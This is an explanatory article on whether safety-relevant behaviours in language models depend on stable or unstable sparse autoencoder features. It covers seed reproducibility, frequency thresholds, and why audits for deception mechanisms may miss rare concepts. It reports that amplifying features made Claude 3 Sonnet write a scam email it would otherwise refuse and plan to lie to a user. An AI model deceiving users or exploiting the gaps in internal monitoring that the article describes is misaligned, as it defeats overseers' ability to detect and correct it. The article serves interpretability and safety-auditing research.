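# Are safety-relevant behaviours carried by a model's stable features or its unstable ones?

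## What "stable core" and "unstable tail" mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers break a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name, then test by experiment which parts a given behaviour depends on. Developers have begun to use this work in safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document that accompanies that model, has a section of "white-box" investigations, which are tests that look at the model's internals. A later Anthropic system card lists large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity on records of its training.

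When researchers run the most common method for finding such parts twice on one model, changing only the random starting point, some parts come back and others do not. Those that come back in nearly every run make up the stable core, and those that come back in almost none make up the unstable tail. Parts in the tail tend to be rarely active, and dangerous behaviour is usually rare as well, so the parts a safety auditor is looking for may be the ones the method recovers least reliably. Testing this requires some care with the word "tail", which people use for several different things.

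### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. According to a second hypothesis, superposition, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If so, each number in an activation is involved in many concepts, and reading the numbers one by one won't show which concepts are present.

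A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that tries to undo this mixing. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies each $f_i(x)$ by that feature's own direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

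$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most activations to zero. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations on each token.

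Suppose a model's activations have just two numbers, and set $b$ to zero. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the activation (3, 4) perfectly by using its two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. Adding a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), lets one feature at strength 5 reconstruct it perfectly for a penalty of $5\lambda$. This lowers the penalty by $2\lambda$ on every token where the activation occurs. If it occurs on one token in a million, the average reduction is two millionths of $\lambda$ per token, so an SAE with a limited number of features will almost certainly use the feature for something else. The model still produces the activation (3, 4), and the smaller SAE still reconstructs it, but no single feature represents it for a reader to look up.

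Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers describe even this set of features as incomplete.

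To compare dictionaries from different seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts two features as a match when the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. A feature's reappearance probability is the chance that an SAE from another seed contains a match. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%; features in between are neither. When a feature fails to reappear, the other runs may still cover the same region of the space with different directions.

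### Four senses of "tail"

A feature may belong to a "tail" because it is rarely active, that is, because it fires on a small share of tokens. It may belong there because it is not reproducible across runs. People also use the word for features of small average effect, whose removal hardly changes the model's output when one averages over ordinary text. And they use it for features tied to a rare behaviour, something the model seldom does. Each of these can be true of a feature while the other three are false, as some invented cases show:

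- A feature fires only on the first token of a document and marks the document's language. It is active on perhaps one token in several thousand. Every run recovers it, all the later predictions depend on it, and writing in the right language is about as common a behaviour as there is.
- A model encodes the tone of a passage in a block of twenty dimensions with no preferred axes. Each SAE lays down its own twenty axes there, and by chance a given axis finds a match in another run less than one time in a hundred. Yet these features are active all the time, and removing any of them damages ordinary text.
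- A feature fires on every second token, and every run finds it. The later layers make no use of it, so its removal changes nothing.
- A feature registers that the user has asked for a piece of writing. It is frequent, stable and indispensable. The model also needs it to write a ransom note, which it does once in ten million conversations.

In real dictionaries, the first two senses overlap, though perhaps loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable across seeds, while rare or context-specific ones vary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often activation frequency alone would rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one, where chance is 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70m,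 a small open model, and 0.49 on GPT-2 small. How closely other features in the same dictionary crowd around a given one, a purely geometric property, scored 0.82 on Pythia-70m. But the study excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once in 13,000. Frequency could still matter a good deal among these rarer features, where many of the safety worries lie.

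The last two senses are also easy to confuse, and confusing them does more damage. Researchers usually measure a feature's average effect on ordinary text. A feature that has an effect only during a rare behaviour will score low on this measure, however decisive it is when the behaviour occurs. A finding that unstable features have little average effect therefore does not show whether they matter for safety.

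### Three kinds of reproducibility

The comparison across SAE seeds holds the model fixed and varies only the SAE. *Position* (2025), a paper urging the field to measure consistency across seeds routinely, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, where 1 means equivalent dictionaries. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so good performance on other measures cannot replace this check.

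A result can also change with the sample of prompts. This is best known from circuit discovery, which looks for the subset of a model's internal connections that carries out a task. The usual methods score each connection by its average importance over a set of prompts and keep the highest scorers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that these scores are estimates from a sample, yet researchers seldom report their uncertainty. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates two sources of change. Drawing new prompts of the same form shifts the circuit somewhat, though a better scoring method reduces the shift. Rewording the prompts can change the circuit almost completely. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fall into two groups, with circuits that overlap substantially within each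 group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model actually uses different circuits for different wordings, so a larger sample will not remove the variation. By the same reasoning, an auditor who traces a harmful behaviour with one set of wordings may have found only one of several circuits that produce it.

The most demanding comparison is between independently trained models. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that such models learn the same algorithms, from a strong one, that their internal representations converge. They find more support for the weak claim.

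*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives a clear example of the difference. Schiffman looks for directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the model's output on a chosen task. The few directions that score highest on the two measures combined form a candidate core. Schiffman then tests whether the core is sufficient, meaning the model can still do the task with everything else at that layer removed, and necessary, meaning performance falls to about chance when the core is removed.

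Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a simple random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each model three dimensions out of 64 were both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. The models' cores lay nearly at right angles to one another, so a cosine test of the kind used for SAE features would have classified them as unrelated. After a linear change of coordinates, however, their contents correlated at about 0.99.

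In six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single axis controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the axis correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. In a harder task, working out which of two named people receives a drink, a core at the final token was enough to steer the answer. But removing that core left the behaviour largely intact, and Schiffman had to remove cores at two places to disrupt it.

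Grammatical agreement is among the most frequent behaviours of a language model, and Schiffman leaves safety-critical behaviours to future work. The method also needs a task specified in advance, so it cannot find behaviours that nobody suspected.

### Two hypotheses

The tail hypothesis starts from the rarity of some safety-relevant concepts in the training data. Text about a specific way of misleading one's overseers, for example, makes up a tiny share of any corpus. A dictionary is trained to minimise average loss, and a feature for a rare concept lowers that loss very little, as in the two-number example above. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) warn in *Decoding Dark Matter* that rare features may represent risks or safety violations, and that training to minimise average loss often overlooks them. The term "dark matter" comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).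 Olah suggested that the vast majority of a network's features might be too rare to observe, though he also thought their rarity made them less important. On the tail hypothesis, rare features still matter for safety because one successful deception can do great harm, even if deception is rare.

The core hypothesis is that stable features carry safety-relevant behaviours. To change what a model does across many topics and wordings, an internal signal has to be usable by many later parts of the network. That requires a strong and consistent direction, which an SAE is good at finding. Harm and deceit are also common subjects in fiction and news. Some evidence supports the hypothesis. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that harmful responses depend on a very small set of a model's parameters, much of it shared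 between unrelated types of harm. They claim only that these parameters are necessary, and parameters are not features, so an SAE might still lack a matching direction. Templeton and colleagues did find features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in a general-purpose dictionary, but they warn against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

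Both hypotheses could hold for different parts of one behaviour. Knowledge of an obscure poison might sit in the tail while the readiness to answer questions about poisons sits in the core. For any single concept or behaviour, however, they predict different results:

| Test | Tail hypothesis | Core hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE from many seeds | Its features return less often than ordinary ones, or never appear | Its features return in nearly every run |
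| Enlarge the dictionary, or add text on the subject | New features for it appear | Little changes |
| Remove the unstable features | The behaviour weakens while average performance barely moves | The behaviour persists |
| Look for its direction with fresh prompts | The direction shifts from sample to sample | Much the same direction returns and steers the behaviour across topics |

The words "or never appear" in the first row refer to concepts that every run misses. These concepts produce no unstable features, so counting how often features reappear cannot detect them. Finding these gaps requires a tool outside the SAE, such as a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from the activations.

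### What a clean search is worth

Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is a different task from finding one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed listing all of a model's features as a promising way to become confident that it will never deliberately deceive. An incomplete list cannot provide that confidence, and *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that an investigator who finds no deception circuit may have missed one.

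How much this matters depends on the chance of a miss. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains some mechanism for deceiving its overseers, searches a dictionary for it and finds nothing. If the search would catch such a mechanism 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6%, but if it would catch it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%. The core hypothesis implies something like the first case and the tail hypothesis something like the second. Repeating the search on SAEs trained with new seeds helps if the misses are independent. But if one SAE missed a concept because it is too rare, the next one will probably miss it too, and the auditor may learn little more from ten searches that find nothing than from one.

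## Ninety-six autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much an SAE's features depend on its seed by training the same SAE 96 times on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each SAE took in the activations after layer 7, which have 768 numbers per token. It reconstructed them from a dictionary of 16,384 features, using only the 64 most active on each token. All 96 trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

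One SAE serves as the anchor. The estimated reappearance probability of each of its features is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match, which requires a cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. The term after the sum is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with matches in 60 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated reappearance probability of about 0.63. A feature is "unstable" if it has at most 4 matches (5% of 95 is 4.75) and "stable" if it has at least 91 (95% of 95 is 90.25).

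Coincidence explains almost none of these matches. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, no pair of features reached 0.7. The number of runs matters more. With 96 SAEs, each feature gets 95 comparisons, and a feature with a true 10% chance of reappearing has only about a 3% chance of matching 4 or fewer times. With three SAEs, the number Lim and colleagues used for most of their results, each feature gets two comparisons. A feature with an even chance of reappearing would then count as stable a quarter of the time and as unstable another quarter.

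In the GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of the features (roughly 8,500) were stable and about 10% (roughly 1,600) were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Its distribution has a high peak near 1 and a lower one near 0, with relatively few features in the middle.

### Why other studies find less agreement

Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

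The GPT-2 figure to compare with the 30% is 75%, not 52%, because the 75% is an average reappearance probability, which also describes one pair of runs. Part of the remaining gap comes from how Paulo and Belrose define a shared feature. They pair features one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

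Dictionary size probably explains some of the rest, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched. But the effect of size varies. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features across several models. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the larger dictionary cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9%, while at layer 7 of Pythia-160M it raised the share from 6% to 47%.

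Every run in these studies also used the same training data order. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match, so SAEs that differ in both data order and starting weights may agree less than these figures suggest.

### How rare the unstable features are

In GPT-2, stable features fire on an average of 0.44% of tokens, or about once in 230, while unstable features fire on 0.18%, or about once in 550. Each token activates about 64 of the 16,384 features, so the average across the whole dictionary is about 0.39%. Unstable features therefore fire a little less than half as often as the average feature.

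Some unstable features may be far rarer than this average. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features in their first SAE had matches in all eight other SAEs, while the least frequent had matches in none. But many features without any match fired more often than features that appeared in every run.

*Position* covers a wider range of frequencies, using TopK SAEs trained on the same small model. For the 33 features that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens, the average cosine between matched features was 0.96. For the 10,013 features that fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million, it was 0.84. For the 127 rarest, which fired fewer than 2.4 times per million, it was 0.51. Unstable GPT-2 features fire about 1,800 times per million tokens on average, which would put them in the second most frequent of the paper's five groups. So the rarest features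 are the least stable, but most of the instability that researchers have measured is in features that fire much more often.

### What the unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model read fifteen passages in which each feature fired and write a short explanation of what the feature responds to. The model then used this explanation to predict which of fourteen other passages would make the feature fire. The share of correct predictions is the feature's detection score. A perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

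Explanations for unstable features mostly concerned the surface of the text, such as capitalisation, punctuation or the letters "wr" at the start of a word. Those for stable features more often concerned meaning or grammar, such as the phrase "so as to" and other ways of stating a purpose. Among features with reasonably good detection scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. After reading 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones as stable or unstable.

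This counts somewhat against the tail hypothesis, since a detector for words that begin with "wr" seems unlikely to carry deception. But features that detect surface form can still matter for safety, because the trigger for a backdoor (a behaviour that someone has planted in a model during training) can be just an unusual string of letters.

A convincing explanation is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable, but many of the explanations still earned high detection scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found that explanation scores and reconstruction quality were similar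 for trained and random Pythia models of many sizes.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only a short way from theirs. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 for the quality of explanations, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model through its features. Stability across seeds does separate a trained GPT-2 from a random one, but it cannot show that a given unstable feature is noise, because a feature can also fail to reappear for other reasons.

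### Removing features from the reconstruction

To see how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen features to zero and measured the effect on explained variance, the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the reconstruction captures. They also measured GPT-2's loss in predicting the next token when the damaged reconstruction replaced its own activation at layer 7.

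Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Four times 0.18% is 0.72%, so the unstable set was active more often in total than the stable set. But removing it lowered explained variance only slightly and changed the prediction loss modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage on both measures.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used selections from this pool to initialise new SAEs, which they trained for about two million tokens. An SAE initialised with the most reproducible features recovered nearly all of the original's explained variance. One initialised with the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and had the same amount of training.

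However, the unstable directions presumably help reduce the reconstruction error. During the brief training that followed, some of the reproducible features turned into less reproducible ones, and training changes directions to reduce that error.

### How the type of SAE changes the result

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE with the same dictionary size on the same layer. The original type uses a penalty to keep most features inactive. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and turns the feature off when its activation is below that threshold.

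| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (original type) | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Penalty (original type) | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
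| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Every row uses the same model and layer, yet the unstable share ranges from 0.3% to 11.8%. Whether a feature is unstable therefore depends partly on the SAE and not only on GPT-2. Some of the more stable SAE types also reconstruct activations less accurately. With about 60 active features per token, the penalty type leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. Poorer reconstruction cannot fully explain the greater stability, however, since JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features.

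Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for the TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

A change to the training objective can have a much larger effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that three seeds had in common from under 2% to about 35%, by a criterion as strict as Paulo and Belrose's. It also raised the share of steering attempts that had the expected effect from 6% to 13%.

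But the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary's 16,384 features, leaving 1,699 alive. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this smaller effective size, and say such pruning is useful only if it spares the features that later applications need. Nobody knows in advance which features a safety audit will need, and a training method that discards weakly used ones may make a dictionary more reproducible by removing the rare concepts the auditor is looking for.

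### One region, many sets of directions

A feature can fail to reappear even though the next SAE has captured the same information. Two SAEs can cover the same dimensions equally well with different directions, which is called basis ambiguity. Similarly, a map's grid lines can run north–south and east–west or be turned by thirty degrees. Both grids give every place a pair of coordinates, and nothing in the landscape favours one over the other.

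To test whether basis ambiguity could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 100 known true features in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 pointed in unrelated directions, and the last 20 all lay in a single plane. They made each artificial activation by adding up eight of the features, then trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds.

Features corresponding to the first 80 reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. Those corresponding to the 20 in the plane matched poorly and reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As a group, however, they covered subspaces that were much more similar from seed to seed than expected by chance.

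Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the figure of 0.25, even here. Since a match allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, four features spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. Such a low figure suggests that the SAEs have very few features in the plane, or that their features lie partly outside it and include parts of the other 80.

The real GPT-2 features show a similar but weaker pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions effectively uses. Out of a possible 768, it was about 500 for the unstable features and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted quite accurately for the unstable features in other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

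So the unstable features tend to occupy the same part of the space in each run, but that part is large. It covers 500 of the 768 dimensions, a much looser grouping than two out of 32, and an auditor who knows only that a concept lies somewhere in it has learned little. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their evidence does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a related account based on the shape of concepts. The paper uses "manifold" loosely to mean a curved surface of few dimensions on which a model arranges the values of a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl-like surface whose dimensions are hue and lightness. Moving an activation from the average position for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changes the model's predictions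 smoothly, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

An SAE can capture such a shape with a small group of features that work together at every point on it, or tile it with features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mostly do something in between, which they call dilution, in which many overlapping features each respond to part of the shape. Several sets of features can represent the same shape equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different sets.

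In their synthetic tests, capture worked best when the SAE used about as many active features as the data contained, and allowing more led to dilution. This fits the TopK SAE results, where the unstable share in GPT-2 rose from 5% to 12% as the number of active features rose from 32 to 80. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 64% with 64 active features to 3% with 256. Most features in the dictionary with 256 active features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

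Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions, which they share with many others, reappear more often than isolated ones. This does not fit easily with the idea that basis ambiguity causes instability. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90 and a higher one in the most crowded regions, while the next-closest direction showed almost no correlation. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that a crowded feature simply matches any direction that happens to lie nearby.

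This is good evidence that the stable matches are real, but we learn less from it about the features without a match, which Gerasimov and colleagues set out to explain. Some of these features may come from basis ambiguity, while others, particularly the isolated ones, may be accidents of the starting weights.

### What average loss leaves out

The masking result cannot distinguish between the tail and core hypotheses, because it measures average loss on ordinary text. A feature's contribution to that average is the share of tokens on which it fires multiplied by the average change in loss on those tokens.

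Take a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens and changes the loss by 5 nats when it fires. A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms, and 5 nats is enough to raise the probability of a particular word from 0.5% to 74%. On those occasions the feature more or less decides what the model writes. Yet its effect on the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 5 = 0.0000005 \text{ nats per token.}$$

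This effect on the average loss is less than a third of the effect of a feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens, like the average unstable feature in GPT-2, and changes the loss by only a thousandth of a nat each time. No one would notice if either feature were removed.

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, then check the result by its perplexity, a measure of average prediction error. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) shows that this check can miss changes to the model's features. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to seven bits each, perplexity improved by more than 5%. However, of the features that fired on more than one token in a thousand, 18.7% stopped closely following their original pattern of activation. Duan did not test whether this changed the model's behaviour.

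Very rare features are absent from most of these measurements simply because the text samples are too small. Gerasimov and colleagues drew the passages for their explanations from two million tokens. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens has about an 18% chance of firing even once in a sample of that size. Such a sample would contain too few examples of the feature for anyone to write an explanation of it or check one.

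The training procedure also works against such features. Gerasimov and colleagues treat a feature as dead if it has not fired for 20 batches in a row, or about 164,000 tokens. To avoid wasting part of the dictionary, they then train dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear only about 100 times in a billion tokens of training text. A feature for it would count as dead about 98% of the time, and during those periods training would push it to represent something more common.

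Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic activations, built from 3,200 known features, to show how strongly a feature's frequency affects whether an SAE recovers it. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other types of SAE recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent, even though the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance. The size of the dictionary also affects how rare a concept can be and still have its own feature.

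The unstable features in GPT-2 are therefore mostly much more common than the ones that worry safety researchers. The average unstable feature fires about 18,000 times as often as the once-in-10-million feature. A concept that rare would probably have no feature in any of the 96 SAEs, so the count of unstable features would miss it. The 10% figure is evidence about moderately common features, many of them related to spelling. It provides little evidence either way about a model's rarest behaviours, and none about common safety-relevant behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request.

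Basis ambiguity creates a more practical problem for auditors. If a model represents a dangerous concept in a region that each SAE divides differently, a search for a single feature with the right description may fail even though the SAE reconstructs the concept well. Training more SAEs would help, since a direction with a reappearance probability of 0.05 has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten new SAEs, and more than a 99% chance in 95. A linear probe would also help, because it does not depend on how an SAE divides the region.

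Experiments that remove features have a similar weakness. If several features together represent a concept, removing one may change little because the others still represent most of it. A better test would remove all the unstable features together, on prompts that elicit a particular harmful behaviour, and measure that behaviour instead of the average loss. Gerasimov and colleagues did not run such a test, and GPT-2 would be a poor model for it because it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

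## How rare a concept can be and still get its own feature

A large language model has learned far more concepts than any SAE has features, so some concepts must lack their own feature. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts lack one, using the three SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

### The completeness test

To check whether a concept had its own feature, the researchers gave Sonnet a short phrase containing it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet explained what each feature responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation gave the concept, or part of it, as the feature's main subject. An explanation that singled Feynman out would barely pass, and one that mentioned him only as an example of a mid-century physicist would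 fail.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary. So the dictionary clearly lacks features for some boroughs the model has learned about.

The researchers then checked how the presence of a feature relates to how often the concept appears in text. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted that name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A few counts are still too high, because a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Elements that appear often almost always had a feature, but elements that appear rarely or not at all did not have one. In all four categories, the larger dictionaries had features for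 rarer concepts.

SAEs trained on images can have the same kind of gap. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on a model's representations of bird photographs. The SAE had no feature for purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the photographs.

### The frequency threshold

The chance that a concept has its own feature rises with its frequency along an S-shaped curve. In each of the three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counts as live if it fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The shares of dead features that Templeton and colleagues report give these approximate thresholds:

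| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so the threshold frequency for a concept to get its own feature changed by a factor of about 11.

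The researchers draw a rule of thumb from this. A dictionary should need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. When they adjusted each curve for the number of live features, all three nearly coincided, which is some reason to trust the rule. But it rests on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and a billion is more than 80 times the number of live features in the largest of them.

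They also tentatively suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as common as the first. If a dictionary contained only the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

The threshold is a count of mentions, which differs from how often a feature fires. A feature can fire on many tokens around a single mention, or on text that describes the subject without naming it. In the largest dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 12 million live features are active on an average token, so the average live feature fires on at most one token in 40,000. A concept mentioned about 300 times less often than that still has an even chance of getting its own feature.

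If the rule also holds for GPT-2, the threshold for an SAE with 16,384 features would be about one mention in 16,000 tokens. A concept mentioned once in 10 million tokens would be about 600 times too rare to meet it, but would have a roughly even chance of getting its own feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

Some features counted as dead may just be very rare. A feature that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary could therefore have somewhat more than 12 million live features, though the researchers also expect better training to reduce the number of dead ones.

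### Two caveats

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader features can represent it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. An auditor looking for a dangerous concept may not know which combination of features represents it.

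The second caveat is that a concept's rarity in either the SAEs' training data or Sonnet's could explain the missing features. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the SAEs' data sets the threshold, adding text about a rare concept to that data should produce a feature for it. If Sonnet's data sets the threshold, perhaps because the model represents rare concepts less distinctly, the extra text may help less.

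The frequencies also come from ordinary text. The SAEs' training data contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude. A concept could therefore be common in those conversations and still fall below the threshold because it is rare in web pages and books.

### The safety-relevant features

The same dictionaries contain features for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails, sudden betrayals and biological weapons. The researchers found most of their examples by giving Sonnet prompts on a subject and checking which features were most active. Several of these features change the model's behaviour when amplified. With the scam-email feature set to ten times its highest normal activation, Sonnet wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. With the secrecy feature set to five times its highest normal activation, it planned in its working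 notes to lie to the user.

These experiments show that an SAE trained without labels can find features for dangerous subjects, and that these features can affect the model's output. They don't show what the features do in normal use, since interesting effects usually required activations higher than any in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues say they have shown only that many features are plausibly useful for safety.

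The list is also a poor guide to rare concepts. The researchers report no equivalent of the 60% figure for London boroughs, so we don't know how many dangerous subjects lack a feature. They expected to find the features they did, because the model's training text must have included many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. These subjects are probably well above the threshold. The examples for secrecy and sycophantic praise come from the smallest dictionary, and those for biological weapons and betrayal come from the largest, which would make sense if more specific subjects are rarer. But the researchers don't say whether the smaller dictionaries lacked features for biological weapons and betrayal.

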